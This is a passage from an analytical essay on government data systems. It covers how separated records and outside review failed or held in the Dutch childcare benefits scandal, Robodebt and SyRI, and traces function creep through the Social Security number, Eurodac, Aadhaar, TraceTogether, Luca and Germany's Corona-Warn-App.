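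In March 2017 a lawyer inside the administration advised in a memo that it had wronged the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation that August but had no power to order it. Parents also appealed for years to the courts, which did have that power, but the country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, kept ruling that the law required full repayment. Judges also often worked from incomplete files, because the administration supplied the evidence.

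The court reversed its position in October 2019 and held that the law had allowed proportionate repayment. By then, two members of parliament and a few journalists had spent years extracting documents. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the administration. The cabinet resigned a month later. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, so the minimum cost is €1.2 billion and the actual cost is much higher.

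One administration did nearly everything, but dividing the work would not necessarily have prevented the scandal. The appeal court agreed with the administration for years, even though it was a separate institution that the administration couldn't give orders to.

### Robodebt

Australia divided the work further. The Australian Taxation Office held the income data, and the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, used it to find debts. A third body, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it.

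The two agencies had compared their records for years before the scheme that Australians call Robodebt. They treated a mismatch between the income a person declared and the income the employer reported as a reason to look further. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the people concerned, and asked employers for details if necessary. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the person had to explain the mismatch, and software calculated a debt if the explanation was missing or inadequate. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips more than five years old.

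The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the calculation. The software took the person's annual income from the tax data and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, it treated the difference as income the person had hidden.

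In a simplified example, a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then spends thirteen fortnights on benefits and truthfully reports no income. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
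| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment across thirteen fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The annual figure and the division are both correct, but the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from the tax office's annual figure. Let b(y) be the benefit due to someone with fortnightly income y, and ȳ her average fortnightly income for the year. An honest claimant who earned y in a given fortnight received b(y), and the software calculated a supposed overpayment of b(y) − b(ȳ) whenever ȳ was larger than y. The difference is zero if she earns the same amount all year. With uneven earnings, the errors don't cancel out, because the student claimed no benefit in the high-earning fortnights, so there was nothing to credit.

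Sometimes the department averaged income over the employment period the employer had reported instead of the whole year. That would have been accurate for this student if her employer had entered the correct dates. It still gave wrong results for people whose hours varied from week to week, as casual workers' hours do. An expert engaged by the later royal commission points out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

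According to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

A person applying Robodebt's rule with a pocket calculator would have made the same mistake, although the scheme is often described as an algorithm that went wrong. The welfare agency, now called Services Australia, lists a "manual intervention process" as the scheme's first version. Software mattered because it let the department apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people without paying staff to telephone those people's employers.

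### Who could have stopped Robodebt

The tax office could in principle have refused to supply the data. But it had a long-standing arrangement with the welfare agency, and its figures were accurate as annual totals. To see the problem, it would have had to ask how the welfare agency would use them. *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* (King, 2023) reports that the royal commission questioned whether the exchanges were lawful at all. The national audit office (ANAO) calls the commission's findings about possible privacy breaches significant, given how often the two agencies exchanged data and how much they sent.

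The Department of Social Services was better placed to object. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

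After a wave of bad publicity, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017. Officials falsely told the Ombudsman's staff that Human Services had revised its use of averaging after the 2014 advice and that the change had removed the legal objection. The commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the investigation, and it classed this as serious corrupt conduct. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the department, which had paused it in January, restarted it. The Ombudsman was independent of both departments but relied on them for the documents. Its finding also let the scheme's defenders say that an independent body had cleared it.

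Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and from 2017 several of its members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department mostly accepted these rulings instead of appealing, which would have led to a published decision and perhaps to a court. Since the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept sending the same letters to everyone else.

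The scheme ended after claimants with free legal help brought test cases in the Federal Court. While defending them, the government asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, whether averaging was lawful, and was told in September 2019 that parts of it were not. In November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid with the government's consent. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

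The Australian Government conceded only once it had to defend averaging before a judge, about five years after lawyers at Social Services had first warned about it. Later, under a new party, the government said the scheme had ended because the Federal Court found it unlawful. That slightly overstates the court's role, since the government had already conceded.

### SyRI

The Dutch SyRI system, whose name stands for "system risk indication", divided the work most of all. It searched for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment by combining files from many public bodies. The judgment that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes the procedure:

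1. Two or more bodies, such as a municipality, the tax administration and the employee insurance agency, agreed on a project and asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run it.
2. They sent their files to a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau, which the judgment translates as the Benefits Intelligence Agency. It joined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. The foundation ran a risk model on the coded records. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged anyone whose total passed a threshold.
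4. The foundation turned the codes of the flagged people back into names and sent their data to the analysis unit of the Social Affairs inspectorate, which removed cases it thought had an innocent explanation.
5. The minister sent risk reports on the remaining people to the bodies in the project, which could then investigate.

A risk report couldn't by itself justify stopping a benefit. The foundation had to destroy its files within four weeks of passing on the results.

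The foundation held both the coded records and the key to the codes, which weakened a separation of identity, data and decisions that was impressive on paper. The codes protected people from outsiders and carelessness more than from the foundation itself. The foundation also kept the source files of two whole projects for almost a year and a half after the deadline for destroying them, as the state secretary Tamara van Ark told the opposition politician Kathalijne Buitenweg (Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)*, 2018).

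The inspectorate also had several jobs. It validated the risk model, analysed the flagged cases, and could join a project as one of the bodies that wanted results. It also sat on the steering group that advised the minister on whether to approve projects. The group's other members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice wasn't binding. The court said it could not tell whether the units inside the inspectorate were properly separate, because the state had not explained this. The minister approved the projects, was legally responsible for the data and issued the reports.

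The state cited the foundation and the separate analysis unit as safeguards. The court took them into account but ruled on 5 February 2020 that they were not enough to satisfy the right to respect for private life. Each body judged only whether its own files were necessary for a project. Nobody independent checked beforehand what all the files would reveal together, although the law allowed seventeen broad categories of data. The state also kept the risk model secret, even from the judges, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it. The court therefore couldn't check whether the model discriminated against poor or immigrant neighbourhoods, the only places the government had used it. Nobody had to tell people about a risk report, so they could hardly defend themselves against one.

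Because of this secrecy, nobody outside the government can say what was wrong with the model's scoring. To see why the secrecy mattered, suppose hypothetically that 2 percent of 20,000 residents commit fraud, and the model flags 70 percent of them and 3 percent of everyone else. It flags 280 fraudsters and 588 innocent people, so about two thirds of those flagged are innocent. The analysts could remove many of these innocent people from the list, but residents had no way of knowing how carefully the analysts did this.

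SyRI's known results are poor. In the town of Capelle aan den IJssel, it produced risk reports on 137 people, which led to a list of 41 addresses. Van Ark first told parliament that the data had been destroyed and the process could no longer be reconstructed. An exchange the next year (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019) established that the reports had played no part in the Capelle investigations because somebody had filled in data fields incorrectly. A further exchange (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020) revealed that a draft of the project's evaluation had said that SyRI led to no investigations. The final version left this out, and Van Ark couldn't find out why. Inspectors in the same town had meanwhile looked at 113 files selected without SyRI and found no violation in 62 of them, so the older method did find some violations.

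One participating body, the city of Rotterdam, did refuse to go on. In 2018 it announced that SyRI would combine the data of all households in two neighbourhoods, Bloemhof and Hillesluis (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis*, 2018). A majority of the city council thought the project could continue, but the mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped it in 2019 because he doubted that it was lawful, according to a letter the trade union FNV sent to the council in 2021. He could do this because the minister does not decide whether a municipality joins a project. The refusal protected only those two neighbourhoods, whereas the judgment about seven months later applied to the whole country.

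### Divided records and outside review

| | Childcare benefits | Robodebt | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the records | Tax administration | Tax office | Many public bodies |
| Ran the rule on them | Tax administration | Welfare agency | A foundation, then the inspectorate |
| Acted on the result | Tax administration | Welfare agency | The bodies in the project |
| Heard the first objection | Tax administration | Welfare agency | The body that had acted |
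| People harmed | More than 40,000 parents | About 433,000 people with debts | Unknown, with no investigations in Capelle |
| What ended it | Press, parliament and a change in case law | Test cases and the government's own legal advice | A court judgment |

Of the three systems, SyRI divided decision-making the most and did the least visible harm, but the division deserves little of the credit. SyRI ran only five projects after it got its own law in 2014. Its reports couldn't lead directly to a sanction, but it might well have done more damage if it had worked better.

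Robodebt is more informative because one agency held the records and another made the decisions, yet the scheme still produced hundreds of thousands of false debts. This one case shows that separate custody does not protect people by itself. The tax office had agreed to supply the data routinely, so its separate position gave claimants little protection. Both agencies also answered to the same cabinet, which had approved the scheme and was counting on the savings.

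These three cases can't show that separate custody is useless. They are well known because they went wrong. When a custodian quietly turns down a bad request, no scandal or royal commission follows, so nobody knows how often that has happened.

The evidence for independent review is stronger but also mixed. In all three cases, the decisive pressure came from people the agency couldn't command. Yet the Dutch appeal court supported the repayment rule for years, the Australian Ombudsman cleared Robodebt, and the tribunal's correct rulings changed almost nothing. The reviews that worked had access to the real legal question, and their results applied to everyone in the same position. The Ombudsman didn't have that access, and the tribunal's rulings didn't apply that widely. The Dutch appeal court met both conditions but was wrong. No arrangement of institutions reliably corrects that kind of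 error, though parliament and the press eventually did in this case.

The cases suggest that effort is better spent on the last step of the decision than on adding more custodians at the start, at least where the custodians share a government. I would not make a stronger claim even with ten times as many cases, if they were picked the same way.

### Getting the review in earlier

Courts are slow, and a critic could fairly say that they mostly acted after the harm was done. A ruling that a family never owed the money does little to help if the family has already lost its home. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government abandoned it. The SyRI law was in force for six years before the judgment, and Dutch parents waited even longer.

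Much of the delay came from relying on appeals. Each person who received a Robodebt letter saw only their own debt, and most had no lawyer. An independent body that checked a random sample would not have needed any of them to complain. If 20 percent of debts are wrong, the chance that thirty randomly chosen cases are all correct is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent. A few weeks' work during the pilot would almost certainly have found the fault. But the checkers would have had to compare each debt with the claimant's payslips and the law, because they would have found no errors if they had checked only whether the software averaged correctly.

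Pausing debt collection while someone disputes the debt would also help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends this unless a statute expressly allows collection to continue. The state then has to wait for repayment of valid debts, and some of those debtors will become untraceable. With an average debt of about A$4,000, this seems acceptable, because a wrongful demand for that amount can leave a person on benefits unable to pay their rent.

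The same report recommends publishing the algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts can examine them, and creating or expanding a body to audit such systems. It also recommends legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman and publishing tribunal decisions that involve important points of law. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

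A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the previous tribunal in October 2024. It must publish its significant decisions, so an agency can no longer keep losing on the same argument without the public knowing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four of the six people it investigated. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

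Progress on automated decisions in general has been slower. The government said in 2023 that it was considering a legal framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted the public a year later. From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies will have to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or helps make. A claimant will learn from this that a program was involved, but not whether its rule is lawful.

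The Dutch government did not appeal against the SyRI judgment, partly because the system had not proved its worth, according to State Secretary Van Ark's letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). Van Ark also wrote that she wanted to develop a replacement with better safeguards. The court had declined to order the government to disclose its old risk models or destroy the data it had collected, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

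Within weeks, the coalition that had won the case wrote to the cabinet about another bill, which would let partnerships of public bodies pool and analyse personal data (Platform Burgerrechten, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020). The version Parliament passed in 2024 covers other partnerships, mainly ones that fight organised and financial crime. Each must have a committee to assess whether its data processing is lawful, but these committees, like SyRI's steering group, can only advise.

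Rotterdam has been more cautious with its own system for choosing which benefit recipients to re-examine. The model only selected people for an interview, and an official then decided whether they were entitled to their benefits. The city stopped developing an improved version because it couldn't rule out bias, according to *Reexamining benefit recipients*, its entry in the national register of government algorithms. In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, which looked at Dutch fraud policy over several decades, concluded that a scandal like the one over childcare benefits could happen again.

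## How systems acquire new purposes

The childcare, Robodebt and SyRI systems did harm, or risked it, when used for their original purposes. Governments can also put data systems to new uses later. A government might set up a wage register to calculate pensions, then use it to find parents who owe child support, and then to find people who have overstayed a visa. Each new use may be sensible, but people handed over their data for pensions, and whoever designed the safeguards probably had only pensions in mind.

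### What counts as function creep

When a system acquires new purposes, this is usually called function creep. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Koops notes that hundreds of publications a year use the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

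A system's function is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what someone can do with it. An official who looks up his ex-wife in the wage register misuses it without changing its function. If the police start searching it every day with the custodian's agreement, its function has changed.

A change is transformative if it alters the kind of thing the system does. Adding a million workers to a pension register only makes it bigger, but searching it for suspects makes it a police tool. A change is imperceptible if people see it as a continuation of existing use. For example, the child support office gets access because the pension office has it, then the immigration office gets access because the child support office has it, and nobody asks whether it is still a pension register.

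The word "therewith" means that the change is contestable because people failed to notice it was transformative, so they never got the chance to argue about something they would have had reason to argue about. An earlier summary of the paper, in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, uses this point to distinguish creep from innovation. Both change what a system does, but with creep, too few people acknowledge that the change is big enough to need discussion.

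This condition keeps the definition from covering every unannounced upgrade. It also means that calling something function creep amounts to demanding a debate, which the government may win. A contestable change can be a good one, such as using a phone record to find a kidnapped child. The definition also fits some well-known examples badly. If a parliament argues openly for years about police access and then votes for it, the change is transformative but hardly imperceptible.

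In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz objects that this kind of definition treats creep as an exception. Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems normally change function, because their makers build them to be repurposed. A company that sells face recognition to control a factory gate hopes to sell it later for recording attendance. Legal limits on purpose don't help much, since security agencies have mandates broad enough to override them. The choice of a "proper" purpose also reflects the interests of whoever had the power to define it.

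Kornweitz adds that a new function can have effects before anyone uses it. The United Nations World Food Programme kept biometric data on people who received food aid in conflict areas. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would punish them for supplying data to the Americans. The programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data.

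Repurposing can also expose harm. Kornweitz cites researchers who used an American system for scoring patients' health risks to study racial bias. The system estimated patients' needs from the cost of their past care. Because less had been spent on Black patients, it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients.

Kornweitz is right that it is unsurprising when a store of data attracts new uses. But the claim that functionality is boundless goes too far, because some new uses take an afternoon to add and others require someone to rebuild the system. If repurposing is normal, that difference matters even more, and a separation that makes the next use difficult to add will limit repurposing more than a statement of purpose will.

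### The usual steps

New uses tend to arrive in this order, though few systems go through every step:

1. A body collects data for one purpose and keeps it.
2. A pressing new use appears, such as solving a murder or stopping a large fraud.
3. Officials get access as an exception.
4. The exception becomes routine.
5. The legislature writes the practice into law, usually with some limits.

A custodian is weakest at the second step. If it refuses, there may be a victim whose family can appear on television, whereas agreeing does a small, delayed harm to each of millions of people who don't know about the request. By the fourth step, somebody has built the connection and trained the staff, so the second request takes much less work than the first.

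The law at the end of the process may cut back a practice that had no limits, or give a permanent basis to one that officials had presented as temporary.

The longer data is kept, the more likely it is to acquire a new purpose. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a store of data acquires a new use that nobody later withdraws. The chance of at least one such use is about 19 percent over four years (1 − 0.95⁴) and 64 percent over twenty. These figures are invented, but they show why a deletion date can be worth more than a strict rule about purpose, since a government has to keep resisting new uses for as long as the data exists.

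### The Social Security number

The United States issued the first Social Security numbers in 1936 to track each worker's earnings and calculate a pension. The Social Security Board promised in 1937 to keep its records confidential, and Congress soon put that promise into law. But the promise did not cover the number itself, so an employer, a bank or another agency could use it in its own files without seeing the Social Security file.

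In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they set up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals, because it seemed wasteful for each agency to invent its own. Few agencies acted on the order until computers made a common number useful. The civil service adopted it in 1961, the tax authority in 1962 and the Defense Department in 1967. A 1970 law made banks collect it from their customers. From 1946 until 1972, Social Security cards nevertheless carried a notice that they were not for identification.

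Congress tried to stop the spread of the Social Security number in the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids government agencies to deny people a right or benefit for refusing to give it. But the ban exempts any use that a federal statute requires, and any system that already required the number under a law or regulation before 1975. In 1976, Congress let states demand the number for taxes, welfare, driving licences and vehicle registration. The federal SAVE system for checking citizenship now accepts it too.

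Some of the later limits on the use of the Social Security number have worked. States may no longer print it on driving licences, and Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, replaced its cards in 2018 and 2019 to remove it. These measures make the number harder to steal from a wallet, but they don't affect the databases that already contain it.

The original Social Security file stayed confidential for longer than the limits on the use of the number lasted, although anyone designing a pension system would naturally worry more about the file. A sector-specific identifier would have made the number much less useful to other agencies, but nobody could have computed one in 1936, when clerks kept the records on paper and punched cards.

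### Eurodac

Eurodac is the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. It opened in January 2003 to help decide which country had to handle a person's claim, often the country where they first entered the EU. If someone applied in Germany after applying in Greece, their fingerprints would match those taken in Greece.

The central database stored each person's fingerprints with their sex, the country and date of their asylum application, and a reference number, but not their name. If fingerprints taken in Germany matched a record from Greece, the German office contacted the Greek office, which had the person's file. This kept records separate from identities. The law also allowed only asylum authorities to search the database.

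The European Commission proposed giving police access to Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 and brought it back in 2012. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the Commission had not shown that the police needed it. Supporters argued that police sometimes find fingerprints at the scene of a serious crime and have nowhere else to search for a match. The EU passed the law in 2013, and police could search the database from July 2015.

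The police could search only in a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime, and only after trying other fingerprint databases. A separate verifying authority had to approve each request. That authority could belong to the same organisation as the officers making the request, as long as it acted independently, so the check depended heavily on how each country set up the authority.

Another EU law, passed in 2024 and applicable from 12 June 2026, changes the database much more. It adds names, facial images and copies of identity documents, and lowers the minimum age from fourteen to six. The purposes now include tracking irregular migration, and links to other EU databases let officials check identities across them. Adding names and faces probably matters more than allowing police searches, because it puts identities and records in one place.

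Eurodac follows the usual steps closely but doesn't fit Koops's definition well, because elected politicians and a public regulator argued about nearly every change. That open debate gave weaker protection to the people in the database, who had no vote in any of these decisions and could not refuse to give their fingerprints without putting their claims at risk.

### Aadhaar

India set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in 2009 to give every resident a number, called Aadhaar, backed by fingerprints and iris scans. The main purpose was to pay welfare benefits to the right person and stop anyone from claiming twice. Enrolment was officially voluntary, and more than a billion people now have a number.

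The formal design separated the data well. UIDAI, India's identity authority, held biometric data but no welfare, bank or health records. When a ration shop sent it a number and a fingerprint, it could answer yes or no to whether they matched. But the number was a universal identifier, and every office kept it in its own files.

An early attempt to use the biometric data in a criminal investigation failed. In 2013 Indian federal investigators looking into the rape of a child in Goa wanted to compare fingerprints from the scene with those of the state's enrolled residents. A court ordered UIDAI, the data's custodian, to help. UIDAI appealed, although the nature of the crime made it hard to refuse. It argued, among other things, that its system was not designed for forensic searches and would point to innocent people. In March 2014 the Supreme Court suspended the order and barred UIDAI from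 giving anyone's biometric data to any agency without that person's written consent.

The Aadhaar number spread to new uses much more easily. A 2016 law gave Aadhaar a statutory basis and let private companies use the number under a contract. The government then told people to link the number to their tax records, bank accounts and mobile phones. The stated purpose was to prevent fraud and terrorism, but someone who declined could lose a phone line.

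On 26 September 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and tax by four votes to one, but struck down compulsory linking to bank accounts and phones. It also ended private companies' right to demand authentication under a contract, and cut how long UIDAI could keep authentication records from five years to six months. The dissenting judge would have struck down the whole law.

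Much of the private use has since returned as a voluntary option. Parliament amended the law in 2019 so that banks and phone companies could again offer Aadhaar as one way to prove identity. In January 2025 the government allowed other private bodies, such as hotels, hospitals and online shops, to apply to use Aadhaar for purposes that serve the public interest. A government department must support the application and UIDAI must examine it. In January 2026 UIDAI released an app that lets people show selected details to a hotel or an employer without a query to the central database.

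Using the app is better than handing over a photocopy, and a customer who can use another document has a real choice. But whether use stays voluntary depends on how many businesses keep accepting other documents. The judgment stopped the government from requiring the number for a phone line, but it kept private companies out only briefly, because Parliament could pass a new law and the numbers were already in place.

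### TraceTogether

Singapore released its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones, and later tokens, exchanged encrypted codes with nearby devices by Bluetooth and kept them for 25 days. If the owner caught Covid, contact tracers could ask her to upload the codes, which the government could then decrypt to find the people she had been near. Users held most of the records, while the government held the key and the register of users.

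When someone left Singapore's TraceTogether programme, the government deleted their registration details, and the codes they had exchanged with other devices could no longer be decrypted. The government kept any records the person had already uploaded, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (2021), a parliamentary reply on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI.

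In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, assured the public that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* suggests that his assurance may have encouraged people to join, and take-up passed 70 percent in late December. On 4 January 2021 a home affairs minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (MHA's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021)). The Criminal Procedure Code already let the police demand any data when Balakrishnan gave his assurance.

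The public's understanding of the system had changed, but the software and the police's powers had not, which makes this a good example of an imperceptible change. Balakrishnan took responsibility and said he had been so enamoured of the design that he "got blindsided". He also said it would be "unconscionable" to keep the police from acting on serious crimes, Malay Mail (2021) reports. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) replied that several ministers had given the same blanket assurance, and that the row would not have happened if the government had been clear from the start.

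Within weeks, Parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape, even where other laws allowed wider use. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000 or two years in prison, and agencies had to delete the data after the pandemic, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The new law fell short of the original promise but was considerably stricter than the law before it.

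The exception did not become routine. By April 2022 the police had asked for the data once, for a murder in May 2020 (MHA's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022)). The health ministry stopped all uploads in April 2022. By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted everything except the data from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024)). The deletion duty is the most impressive part of this case, since emergency databases are often kept after the emergency ends.

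### Luca

Many German states used Luca, a private app that replaced the paper lists on which restaurant guests had to leave their contact details. Its designers divided the keys. Stadler, Lueks and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System*, describe how it worked:

1. A guest's phone encrypted a reference to her contact details with a key that the health offices shared, and displayed the result as a square barcode.
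2. The restaurant scanned the code, added a second layer of encryption with its own key and sent the record to Luca's central server.
3. To trace an infection, the health office asked for the records of a particular time. The server passed the request to the restaurant, which removed the outer layer.
4. The health office removed the inner layer and retrieved the guests' names, addresses and phone numbers.

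Reading the list required keys from both the restaurant and the health office, and Luca's operator had neither. Since November 2020, German law had also banned using such data for anything except contact tracing. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), the operator often received police requests and routinely refused them.

On the night of 29 to 30 November 2021, a man suffered a fatal fall near a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, the police asked the local health office for the restaurant's guest list, with the agreement of the public prosecutors. The health office got the records through the normal procedure, apparently by faking an infection at the restaurant, according to 9to5Mac. It gave the police a password-protected spreadsheet with the details of 48 people. The police also took copies of 21 paper forms from the restaurant, as LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's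 *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), the annual report of the state's data protection commissioner, recounts.

The restaurant was used to releasing records whenever the health office asked, so its key gave little protection against a dishonest request from that office. In practice, one official's consent was enough to unlock records protected by two keys, without anyone breaking the encryption. Stadler and colleagues had warned eight months earlier that restaurants could not tell whether a request was legitimate. They were mainly worried about a malicious or coerced operator, but a health office willing to help the police could exploit the same weakness.

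Public bodies disagreed about whether this was legal. The Mainz prosecutors said they had lacked a legal basis and regretted the incident, according to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). The data protection commissioner also found the use unlawful and lodged a formal objection with the state justice ministry. But the chief prosecutors in Koblenz, who supervise the Mainz office, concluded that the access had been lawful. The justice minister offered to explain their reasoning to parliament only in a confidential session (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022).

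The same review found other cases since the ban, all involving paper lists. Prosecutors in Koblenz approved access in two investigations of attempted killings and one of gang theft, because they thought the seriousness of the crimes outweighed the guests' privacy. The statute contains no exception for serious crimes, so they had in effect created one. They dropped a case against a man who had sexually insulted a waitress, because the police had identified him from the slip he filled in and the prosecutors considered that data unusable.

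A comparison with paper lists suggests that Luca's divided keys did some good. A police officer could take a paper list from the counter but needed a health office's help to get Luca's data, and the review found only one case of this. Nobody knows how many paper lists and Luca records the police might have wanted, so the counts can't be properly compared.

Luca was already losing its usefulness when the scandal broke. Hoch (2022), the state's health minister, said that each health office in the state had used it for zero to five tracings from April to October 2021, and that the system had cost €1.7 million but spared thousands of restaurants the paperwork. The state cancelled the contract in early 2022 and stopped requiring restaurants to record their guests.

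### Contact records that stay on the phone

Germany's federal Corona-Warn-App, released in June 2020, used a design by Apple and Google that needed no central list of contacts. Each phone generated a random key every day and used it to derive short codes that changed every ten to twenty minutes. It broadcast these codes by Bluetooth and stored other phones' codes for two weeks.

If the owner tested positive and agreed to warn others, her phone published its daily keys for the days she might have been infectious. Other phones downloaded the keys, computed the codes her phone would have broadcast and looked for them in their own memory. A phone that found enough matches warned its owner. The server had a list of random keys from infected people but no record of whom they had met or where.

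The Mainz police could not have got a guest list from this system, even with the health office's help, because the office had no key and no names. If the police had seized a guest's phone, they would have found codes that meant nothing unless another guest had reported an infection, and even then the codes contained no names.

Data that nobody collected centrally therefore resisted the new use better than data protected by a promise or by keys divided between two holders. This conclusion rests more on how the systems work than on the number of incidents, since the police are known to have obtained app data only once in Singapore and once through Luca. A promise fails if a minister has overlooked a law, and divided keys fail if both holders comply. With the phone-based design, somebody would first have had to write new software and get it onto millions of phones.

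Apple and Google control the phones' operating systems and could still change them in an update, so users have to trust the two companies. The companies also had considerable power over governments. Britain gave up its own centralised contact-tracing app in June 2020, partly because it worked badly on iPhones, which restrict how apps use Bluetooth in the background. Even people who like the result should be uneasy that two companies could restrict a democratic government's choice of health policy.

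The design also left health offices with less information. In a letter published by FragDenStaat (2021), the Rhineland-Palatinate government explained that the federal app collected no contact details, so health offices couldn't use it for tracing. They couldn't phone a contact who ignored the warning, check whether she was isolating, or discover that twenty infected people had been to the same choir practice. Singapore's government says TraceTogether and its other digital tools cut the average contact tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. That is a large gain against a disease that can spread within a few days, though the figure doesn't show how much of it was due to the app.

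But epidemiologists estimated that the app for England and Wales, which used the phone-based design, still prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases in its first three months. When case numbers were high, health offices couldn't call everyone anyway. Berlin's districts gave up full contact tracing and recommended the federal app instead, according to a government reply to the city's parliament. Central records are most valuable when there are few cases and tracers can follow each one, as they did in Singapore for much of the pandemic.

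The phone-based design worked because it could warn people without knowing their names. Few government systems can work without identifying people. A pension office has to know what a worker earned thirty years ago, and an asylum office has to know whether another country has already handled a claim. These offices can keep records for less time, store fewer details and use different codes for the same person in different sectors, but they can't leave all the data with the individual.

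The five cases below were chosen because their data acquired new uses or users. They can show how separations break down, but not how often. A register that has served only one purpose for fifty years would not be among them, and nobody seems to have counted such registers.

| System | First purpose | Later purpose | Separation | How it gave way | What limited the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
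| Social Security number | Recording earnings for pensions | Tax, banking, military and many other files | Confidential earnings records | Other bodies put the number in their own files | The Privacy Act, with large exemptions, and removal from cards |
| Eurodac | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | Police searches and migration control | No names, and access for asylum authorities only | New EU laws | Conditions on each police search |
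| Aadhaar | Paying welfare to the right person | Tax, banks, phones and private services | Biometrics apart from other records | Offices stored a common number, and new laws widened its use | UIDAI's refusal in Goa and the 2018 judgment |
| TraceTogether | Contact tracing | A murder investigation | Records on devices, with the key held by the government | Existing police powers overrode a promise | A list of seven offence categories, then deletion |
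| Luca | Contact tracing | Finding witnesses in Mainz | Separate keys for the restaurant and health offices | The health office obtained the list for the police | Publicity, the regulator and the end of the contract |

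## Legal separation under one executive: United States, 2025 and 2026

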